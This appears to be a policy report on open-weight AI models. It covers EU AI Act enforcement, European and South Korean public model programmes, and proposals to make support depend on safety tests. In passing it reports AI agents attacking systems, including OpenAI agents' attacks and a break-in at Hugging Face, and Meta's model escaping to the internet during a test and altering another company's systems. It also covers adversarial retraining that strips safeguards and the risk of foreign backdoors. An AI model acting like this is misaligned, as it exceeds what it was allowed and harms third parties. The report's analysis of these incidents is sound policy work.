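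The other change concerns the written agreements that companies building high-risk products must have with their component suppliers about the information and help they will get. The amended text now expressly includes suppliers of AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A company that builds a medical device on a downloaded model may therefore need an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with. This could make open models harder to use in hospitals, which would work against a government's efforts to promote them.

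### Enforcement so far

The duties on new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

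The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

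No enforcement action against an open model had become public by early December. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, but they were doing so as possible users rather than as regulators.

The Commission would have trouble using its strongest power, a recall, on an open model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall gets a product back from its users. The Commission could order a developer and perhaps hosting sites to stop offering an open model, but it couldn't get back copies that users had already downloaded,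 so a recall would amount to a withdrawal.

The Commission would have to act before a model is published to do much good, and how far it can do so is unclear. Stan reported that the Commission may evaluate models before release. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* finding that the Act generally exempts testing before release, which made OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face hard to classify. The same report put the AI Office's safety unit at only about 40 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he would like.

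### OpenEuroLLM and public computing

Europe's best-known public project for open models is OpenEuroLLM. Twenty companies, universities and computing centres, led by Charles University in Prague, began work on it in February 2025. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years, of which the EU provides €20.6 million. It aims to build models that are open in the strict sense and handle all the EU's official languages. At the launch, its leaders expected the first main models by mid-2026 and the final ones in 2028. In 2025 the project published small reference models, of about 2 billion parameters each, that help researchers compare languages and datasets.

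The budget is about €12.5 million a year, less than half of what the Allen Institute gets from its American award. If the partners shared it equally, each would have around €620,000 a year. Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, asked in TechCrunch whether such a large consortium could be as focused as a private company. Stasenko runs a private company herself, but the ATOM Project gave American officials the same warning about spreading money too thinly.

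The project's computing time comes mostly from public supercomputers and adds a lot to its real resources. By October 2025, the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to chips and technical help. JUPITER, the largest public machine, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 300 trillion useful operations a second, a training run on the whole machine could reach the systemic-risk threshold in about 16 days. But JUPITER also serves physicists, climate scientists and many others, so no developer gets the whole machine for long. The Commission has also proposed up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help build them.

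### Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023, has received political support as well as money. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral and owned shares in it, also campaigned against strict rules. The final Act kept binding rules but placed its heaviest duties only on models above the threshold.

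In February 2024, less than three months after negotiators agreed on the Act, Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because Mistral's supporters had presented it as an independent European champion of open models. The episode showed that a company favoured by industrial policy can change its strategy as soon as it has won its exemption.

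Mistral later returned to open release for its flagship, publishing the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in December 2025. France's state investment bank had already bought shares in the company, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use its models. Mistral has also signed the whole Code of Practice, including its safety chapter, which Meta refused to do. State support for Mistral has therefore coexisted with safety rules, although neither the investment nor the defence agreement seems to depend on a safety test.

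### Apertus

Switzerland isn't in the EU, but two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre took the Act into account when they built the language model Apertus. They released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published the weights, training data and code. The training data covers more than a thousand languages. The developers removed websites that had opted out of AI crawling from this data, even when others had collected the content before the opt-out.

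Some of the same researchers had measured the effect in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) by training models with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without the opted-out sites. Excluding them made almost no difference to general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where major publishers had opted out. Larger models might be affected more, but for now this is good evidence that copyright rules needn't ruin a general model.

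Apertus was also fairly cheap to train. If each chip performed 300 trillion useful operations a second, its 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations would take nearly 6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $12 million, excluding staff and experiments. Reflection used about 7 million hours on newer chips for one stage of training Beam. Apertus is valuable for research, and the telecoms company Swisscom offers it to businesses, but it was never likely to compete with Kimi.

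### Does regulation explain Europe's weak position?

Lambert and Brand counted Hugging Face downloads of Chinese, American and European models, and found that European models accounted for only 8% of the total. European companies also use Chinese models. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek's V3.

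Many executives think regulation holds Europe back, and in July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Mistral's chief, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. Meta's licensing decisions give their view some support. After complaining about unpredictable regulation in the EU, Meta denied companies based there rights to the multimodal models in its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 families. European researchers therefore could not legally build on some of the best open models of the time. Long before any of the Act's duties applied, investors may also have worried about how strict it would become. But Meta's main dispute with European regulators was over personal data, which the EU protects through a different law.

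The AI Act itself explains much less. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Alibaba and Mistral therefore have the same duties, although a fine would be easier to collect from Mistral, which is based in Paris. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act treats open models more lightly than closed ones, so it can hardly have been a reason to keep a small model closed.

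The timing doesn't fit well either. Mistral stopped publishing its best model's weights eighteen months before the duties applied, and resumed four months after they did. Britain has no equivalent law and attracts more AI investment than most European countries, but it has no leading developer of open language models. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London, but its open Gemma models count as American.

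Funding and computing power explain more of Europe's lag behind the United States in AI than the Act does. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, a record for a European AI company, while Anthropic raised $13 billion. Even if the Act cost Mistral €10 million a year, each year's cost would be 0.6% of what it raised. The EU had only about 5% of the world's high-end AI computing power in 2025, while the United States had roughly three-quarters.

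Venture capital can't be the whole explanation, because China has little of it. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. But China has companies like Alibaba, which promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years and can earn some of it back by renting out machines to run Qwen. European cloud providers hold only about 15% of their own market, so American companies would get much of the hosting income from a popular European model.

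Mistral seems to have reached this conclusion, since in June 2025 it announced its own cloud service with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Hosting income, public purchasing and more chips would probably help European open models more than a weaker AI Act would, because weakening the Act would also free Meta and Moonshot from the duties that Mistral faces.

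## South Korea's competition for national open models and its AI law

South Korea makes developers of open models compete for government support. In the second half of 2026, the government expects to spend about 120 billion won ($89 million) renting chips for three teams, roughly twice the three-year budget of the EU-funded OpenEuroLLM. A national AI law with safety duties took effect in January 2026, but none of the contest's models seems large enough to fall under those duties.

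### The contest

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest in June 2025 to build up "sovereign" AI. It wanted models that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Fifteen groups applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud; LG AI Research; the mobile operator SK Telecom; NC AI, an offshoot of a games company; and the start-up Upstage.

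The ministry planned to give each team about 500 advanced chips at first and 1,000 or more later, along with training data that it bought for them to share. Press reports put the total at about 530 billion won ($390 million). In return, the teams promised to publish models that other companies could use commercially, and by early January 2026 all five had put weights on Hugging Face. They mostly kept their training data private, so the models are open-weight rather than strictly open-source.

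The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January. It then admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up it had rejected the previous summer, but eliminated it on 18 August, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Motif had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of general ability, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

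| Team | Model | Index score | Where it came first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | The index | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Nowhere | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Government benchmark and panel of start-up heads | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Outside experts and public panel | Advanced |

The index counted for 25 of the 100 points. Motif received 11.9 of them, and the average was 9.48, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). These figures are close to what the models would get if their index scores were treated as percentages of the 25 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index added only about four points in the contest. Ratings by experts and users counted for another 60 points, and the ministry said that Motif did worse on usability. That is a defensible way to choose a model for Korean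 offices, but it eliminated the strongest model from any country except the United States and China.

Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, but the same three teams went on to the third round. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research until 2025, which is a good reason for the ministry to publish everything it can. There is no sign that he influenced the result. Ten outside experts and a panel of 185 members of the public both ranked LG first.

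None of the remaining competitors is near the original target of 95% of the leading model's score. Upstage's 37 would meet it only if the world's best model scored no more than about 39, and Motif had already scored higher than that. The ministry says the gap to the best models has narrowed since the first round.

According to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026), each surviving team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months, which would cost around 40 billion won to rent. The ministry will choose two finalists, either by the end of 2026 or in February 2027 (reports differ).

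Officials have also decided that the contest isn't enough. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a separate project to compete with the leading Chinese open models. The government has earmarked 4.7 trillion won for it, 39 times what it is spending on the teams' chips this half-year. It would invest the money as equity so that the public can share in the returns, and private companies would have to match the investment. Equity funding may discourage open release, because investors who want a return have a reason to sell access to a model before giving it away. The finalists can join this project or adapt their existing models for particular industries.

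### What makes a model Korean

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, the head of another Korean AI company, accused Upstage of deriving its first contest model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. He had compared a small set of weights that rescale signals inside each model and found a cosine similarity of 0.989, where 1 means the two sets are exactly proportional.

That sounds damning, but unrelated models can score as high. Training usually starts these particular weights at 1, and they often stay positive and fairly close together. If two independent lists have the same average *m* and the same spread *s* around it, their expected cosine similarity is roughly

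*m*² / (*m*² + *s*²).

When the spread is a tenth of the average, this gives 1 / 1.01, or 0.99, even if neither developer has copied anything. A better test subtracts each list's average first and then checks whether the remaining values rise and fall together. Upstage made a similar objection. The next day it showed its training logs and intermediate versions to an audience in Seoul, and Ko soon apologised.

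The case against Naver Cloud was much stronger. One of its models used a vision encoder with almost the same weights as that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a match of about 99% even after subtracting the averages. A vision encoder turns images into numbers a language model can process. Naver acknowledged using an outside encoder but said the core of the model was its own. Critics also found code resembling DeepSeek's in SK Telecom's release. SK Telecom replied that this code only ran the model and was unrelated to how it had trained the weights.

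The ministry decided that teams could use published designs and code but had to train the weights themselves from scratch. Naver had otherwise scored well enough to advance, but it lost its place because it had used a borrowed encoder. In the second round, the ministry kept a minimum standard for originality and gave more points for originality and usefulness.

One advantage of this rule is that a team can use its training records to prove compliance. The rule also tests whether the team could build another model without help. But it allows considerable foreign influence, because a team can train new weights on a Chinese model's answers. Sequoia Capital gives the American example of Thinking Machines, which trained its model Inkling independently, then used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it. Inkling would probably count as original under the Korean rule, but officials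 applying the US Senate's proposed purchasing ban, which covers distillation, would have to decide whether it came "substantially" from Kimi.

The best definition depends on the government's aim. If it wants to guard against a hidden backdoor, a borrowed encoder matters a lot, because nobody in Korea knows how Alibaba trained it. If it wants to avoid losing access, the encoder matters much less, because Alibaba cannot take back Naver's copy. If it wants Koreans to be able to build the next model, the team's skills and chips matter most, and the ministry's rule serves this aim best.

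Safety had less influence on the results. It was one of seven areas in a government benchmark worth 15 of the 100 points, so it counted for about two points if the areas were weighted equally. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, but the published scoring sets a minimum standard only for originality, not for safety. A team could apparently keep its place after publishing a model that helps with cyberattacks, even though borrowing an image encoder could disqualify it.

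### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. To promote AI, the act requires the government to support research, training data and data centres. It also regulates companies, which must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and hiring.

The duties most relevant to open models apply to very large systems. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's exemption for open weights, so the monitoring duty would also apply to open developers, although they could fulfil it only for their own services.

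These duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose a widespread, serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. The training threshold is the same as California's and ten times the European one. When the law took effect, the ministry knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all these conditions.

The contest's models are far below the threshold. LG's first entry used 23 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 11 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (11 × 10¹²) = 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.5% of the threshold. The current entries are larger, and SK Telecom's has 688 billion parameters in total (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). But even if a team ran its 1,000 government chips continuously for six months, at 900 trillion useful operations a second each,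 it would reach only 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about one-seventh of the threshold.

The new frontier project could change this quickly. Its budget includes 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. If each performed 3,000 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in 39 days. The science ministry would then enforce safety duties on a model that it had paid for and the government partly owned, a more direct conflict of interest than the one at the US Commerce Department.

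The penalties are small as well. The government first orders a developer that neglects its safety duties to correct the problem, and fines it up to 30 million won ($22,000) only if it ignores the order. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in January 2027. The chips it lends each team for half a year are worth about 1,300 times the maximum fine, so for now its funding gives it far more influence over these developers than its regulation does.

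### What a middle-sized country can gain

Winning foreign users is a poor reason for South Korea to fund an open model, because those users can already download stronger ones for free. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that several working together could preserve some choice.

A government can still want a model that works well in the national language and that no foreign government can switch off. Bae made a version of this argument in September, writing that "not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model" and that cost, speed, security and specialisation also matter. For example, a model that is mediocre at advanced mathematics may be adequate for a Korean hospital summarising patients' notes on its own servers.

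But the same hospital could use an adapted Chinese or American model. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to abandon the national models once a Korean frontier model exists (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). His argument also applies to a better foreign model, unless the user has a legal or security reason to avoid it.

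### Building or adapting

SK Telecom has done both. In July 2025, a month before the ministry chose the five teams, the company released A.X 4.0, which it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 further on Korean text. It reported a score of 78.3 on KMMLU, a Korean-language knowledge test, against 72.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A country therefore doesn't have to train a model from scratch to get one that works well in its own language.

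Adapting an existing model is also much cheaper than training one from scratch. Upstage trained Solar Open 100B, which uses 12 billion parameters per token, on 19.7 trillion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The comparison below assumes that each chip performs 300 trillion useful operations per second and costs $2 per hour, and that adapting a model of the same kind takes 500 billion tokens of Korean text.

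| | Build from scratch | Adapt a foreign open model |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | About $2.6 million | About $70,000 |
| Knowledge of the training data | Complete | Only the added data |
| Risk of a foreign developer's backdoor | Low, unless the team reuses foreign weights | Higher |
| If the foreign developer stops publishing | The team can train a successor | The team keeps its copy but needs a new base |
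| Dependence on foreign chips | High | Lower for training, the same for use |

Neither cost includes staff, data or failed experiments. If exploratory work takes up 82% of the computing, as Ai2 found in some cases, building from scratch would cost nearly $15 million. A rich country can easily afford that, but keeping up with Kimi costs trillions of won.

Many governments and public bodies have chosen to adapt existing open models. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift counts six national model projects built at least partly on Mistral's models, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen two days after Washington restricted Fable 5 in June. Lawfare interprets the release as a deliberate display of independence from American policy. CFG's *towards european open digital ecosystems* objects that adopting Chinese models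 uncritically only replaces one dependency with another. A city that adopts such a model does depend on its developer for future versions and is exposed to any hidden flaws, but it keeps access to the copy it already holds.

Building models from scratch still leaves South Korea dependent on foreign chips. Of the 4.7 trillion won for the Korean frontier project, 3.9 trillion (83%) would go on Nvidia chips. Upstage is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, which might eventually reduce this dependence. More generally, "sovereign" products from American companies often give countries control over where their data sits but not over the underlying technology, according to a Stanford report described in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026). *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) draws on India and the United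 Arab Emirates to argue that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they needn't depend on the United States or China.

### If the weights stop coming

Adapting open models works only while someone keeps publishing good ones. In October 2026, after Beijing proposed its export controls, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a potential shift in China's long embrace of open weights, with implications for countries that want AI sovereignty. Thorbecke writes in a Straits Times column that a cut-off could hurt the foreign start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models more than China's own AI industry.

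If American and Chinese developers both stopped publishing models at the start of 2027, with the best open model three months behind the closed frontier, the damage would be gradual. Every product built on that model would keep working. But a year later, a country that could only adapt old weights would be about 15 months behind, and attackers with newer models would have had more time to find flaws that its defenders could not. This scenario requires American companies to close their models too, since Muse Spark Open, Beam and Ergo could otherwise serve as replacements. Mistral might also keep publishing.

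Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, countries can do well by adopting what is available. If it is large and progress is fast, the United States has the means and a motive to restrict access, and the best protection may be to control something that the leading countries need. South Korea already has such control because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialised memory in advanced AI chips, while Bulgaria and Denmark have much less to bargain with.

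The Korean contest makes more sense as insurance against losing access to strong open models than as an attempt to win foreign users. While such models remain free, many Korean companies will reasonably use them instead, and the national models may look like a waste of money. If the supply stopped, South Korea would have several teams that had recently trained large models from scratch. Eliminating a strong team every few months fits that goal poorly, because it matters more that the teams keep their staff and chips than that people abroad download their models.

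## Proposals to make support for open models depend on safety tests

A government could help developers publish a model only if the model passes a safety test, a condition South Korea's science ministry does not set. Several recent proposals include this condition, with rewards ranging from legal protection to tens of billions of dollars.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for weights

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a brief from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes the clearest exchange of government support for safety-tested open models. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer argue that developers choose Chinese models largely because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan products around the next one. The leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because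 they fear distillation. They also want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025) identifies limits on output, division of markets and exchanges of information as possible problems for laboratories that cooperate on safety. For example, if a foreign company spreads its distillation requests over three American companies' services, each of the three may receive too few requests to recognise the pattern. They could compare suspicious accounts, but their lawyers may advise against exchanging that information.

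In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect such cooperation. U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies do two things:

- Share information, or help each other, to deal with risks such as theft of models by China, weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control over AI.
- Agree to delay or limit the release, training or use of AI to reduce such a risk, if they notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand.

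If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The bill doesn't require anyone to publish weights. It could even make open models rarer, since companies might agree on security grounds not to release any. The Manhattan condition would make that less likely.

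### Why laboratories might refuse

If Congress passes the Schiff–Banks bill as it stands, the laboratories will get their protection without giving anything in return, so they will have no reason to accept a version that requires them to give up their weights.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the protection is valuable. The essay comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. It cites testimony from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He said antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reassure companies with a policy statement, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, but that wouldn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state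 law.

Even so, the laboratories already cooperate to some extent, and the bill would only give them a defence that they might have to prove in court. In return, under the Manhattan plan, they would publish models they sell. A laboratory would presumably hesitate because Gupta, Fuller and Speer want hosting companies to compete on price in offering those models.

Developers' own safety policies are another obstacle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit to securing the weights of models with the more worrying abilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published policies, so some laboratories would have to rewrite theirs before they could release open models under the trade. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*,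 calls open models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could accept the trade for such models, but perhaps not for any model that developers would choose over Kimi.

The plan's biggest weakness is that a dispute over open models could make the public less safe. If Anthropic declined the plan's terms, it would have less legal protection for warning OpenAI about a new biological risk. It would be better to make open release a condition of something that mainly benefits the company, such as money or government contracts.

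### How old the models would be

The schedule matters as much as the test. AISI estimated that open models match the cyber abilities of closed ones after four to seven months. If that lag holds, an American laboratory that published the weights of its best closed model would be in the following position:

| Time from the closed launch to publication | Position relative to the best other open models |
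|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 to 4 months ahead |
| 6 months | Between 2 months behind and 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | 5 to 8 months behind |

A model published after a year would add little risk, but few developers would choose it over a newer Chinese model unless they specifically wanted an American one. A model published after three months would be very attractive to developers, but attackers would also get its abilities early. The trade therefore helps American open models most when they are published early, which is also when a mistake in testing would do the most damage.

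Since the brief appeared, Reflection and Amazon have published large open models without any such trade, and Meta has published Muse Spark Open. None of the three is obliged to publish another, so the complaint about predictability still stands. But switching models is fairly easy, and most developers probably care more about a model's current quality and price than about a promise of later releases.

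*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a different compromise, in which anyone releasing a frontier model would also have to publish a small model distilled from it, which outsiders could study to make the large one safer. This would give away much less than publishing the large model, and the small model might attract more users than one would expect, since small models account for about three-quarters of downloads from Hugging Face.

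### Who decides and what counts as a pass

In 2024 NTIA advised the federal government to define which models should be tested before their weights become widely available. Two years later, people still disagree about who should do the testing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory reviews by either CAISI or independent verification organisations, and would forbid the release of any model that failed. It says both options depend on a properly funded CAISI. If five laboratories each submitted two models a year, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would come to $1 million per model.

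The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar framework in which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the test would restrain them only when CAISI could finish on time. Because there are about five frontier laboratories, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

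The Manhattan trade could also give a laboratory a reason to fail the safety test. If it wanted antitrust protection but didn't want to publish, failing might let it keep the protection and still keep its weights private. It could also hand over its model late and blame the evaluator for the delay. The contract could deal with this by requiring a laboratory to publish a weaker model by the same date if its first one fails.

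The standard for passing could be absolute or relative. A model would fail an absolute test if it could seriously help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. A relative test measures only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that of existing models, so an American model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro in every dangerous respect would pass easily. The same model might fail an absolute test, even though attackers could use Kimi instead. A relative test seems better for abilities that are already public, as long as an absolute limit stops small increases in risk from accumulating indefinitely.

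### Payment, tiers and stages

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the government publish performance and safety criteria and commit to paying American laboratories that deliver an open model meeting them. Hedlin thinks this needs tens of billions of dollars. Twenty billion dollars would be more than 250 times the National Science Foundation's contribution to the Allen Institute. He also proposes that agencies prefer secure American open models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves, and that closed laboratories be allowed to sell the right to distil their models.

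Hedlin also argues that American leadership would make open models safer everywhere. With its computing power and safety research, the United States could develop better safeguards and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This might work, but only if Chinese developers adopted the safeguards, since attackers would otherwise download the less safe Chinese model. Hedlin's diplomatic argument is more persuasive. China may suspect that American proposals to limit open models are meant to hold back its industry, and it would be less suspicious if the limits also applied to strong American models.

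In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, focus on access rather than money. They want a model's openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Government safety institutes would set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models could stay fully open. Above a threshold, a developer might let approved researchers download the weights, or let people experiment with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Some models might never be safe to release.

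Approved downloads are the weakest part of this plan. Özcan and her co-authors compare them to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which screen applicants. But approved access didn't stop the first Llama's weights from leaking. The controlled environment is safer because the weights stay with the host.

A developer can also move a single model through these stages. SmarterX describes a plan from Thinking Machines Lab to start with a monitored service, widen access only when the evidence supports it, and eventually publish the weights. Problems often take time to appear. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that Meta began selling access to its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that the model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. If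 Meta had published the weights in July, it would have learned of or disclosed the incident too late to withhold them.

### Does restriction only hide the risk?

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models may do harm. (A LessWrong essay with the same title is a separate work.) Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and nine of those offer no AI chips. Most countries therefore cannot train a leading model, and open weights are one of their few ways to get one they control. If governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and smuggled hardware, which nobody can supervise.

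Gomes's evidence mostly concerns other kinds of restriction. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, roughly half as many as Reflection used for one stage of training Beam. So smugglers can get around chip controls, but too few chips get through to end Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Many of those tools are presumably closed services like ChatGPT, whose operators can still watch for misuse.

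His argument also assumes that the use of open models is visible without a ban. That is partly true when a company rents Qwen from an American cloud provider, and a ban might well push that company to a less careful host abroad. But nobody monitors people who run a downloaded model on their own machines, even without a ban.

A test before publication also differs from a ban on a model that people already have. If a model fails the test and stays private, nobody can download its new abilities until another developer matches them. Gomes accepts that limits aimed at extreme capabilities or specific threats can reduce real risks. A condition on a subsidy restricts very little, since a developer who dislikes it can turn down the money.

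Gomes recommends six priorities:

- Fund trials of chips and other hardware that can prove how people are using them.
- Negotiate an international body for AI computing, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.
- Combine several kinds of safeguard, so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster.
- Make companies that distribute open models commercially liable for foreseeable harm.
- Protect civil liberties by requiring several parties to approve any use of the hardware controls, with public logs, outside audits and expiry dates.
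- Loosen export rules for chip makers that build in certified safety features.

The hardware controls are a long way off. Gomes expects existing chips to stay in use for years without them, and says that most secure computing runs on ordinary processors, which are much slower than AI chips. Small models can run on laptops, which such controls would never cover. Foreign buyers may avoid chips that someone else can switch off, much as Anthropic's customers disliked losing Fable 5. A government that wants conditions on open models in 2027 will have to rely on testing and on how developers train their models.

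### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, after postponing it twice. It had promised to test the model under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous abilities. Because users would be able to retrain the model, OpenAI tested both the version it planned to publish and versions it had trained to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

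Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold for both kinds of risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss seemed slightly more capable in biology but did not seem to advance the state of the art substantially. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the methods and recommended improvements, many of which OpenAI adopted.

This is a good model for a public test because it measures what a skilled attacker could turn the weights into. It also shows how much judgment such a test needs, since OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the experiments and decided what to do about the results. Özcan and colleagues, writing shortly before the release, thought the planned testing might set an important precedent but pointed out that no outside body oversaw it. They contrasted it with the decisions of Anthropic, which had flagged a possibly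 high risk of weapons misuse in Claude Opus 4, and DeepSeek, which published an update of R1 that scored higher on a general index.

The result also becomes less reliable over time. OpenAI measured what its own staff could achieve in mid-2025, but people can still download gpt-oss and apply newer training methods to it. An evaluator should therefore leave a margin below the threshold. A start-up may lack the skilled staff and computing to do this work itself, and a public evaluator would need a lot of both to do it for the start-up.

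### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Passing a safety test would mean more if a model's safeguards survived retraining. The most promising such safeguard is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test this. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. A program checked every document against a list of terms related to biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the ones that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

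The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

However, the models were small and hadn't been trained as chatbots, and the questions were only a harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers added other defences, but no combination stopped every attack.

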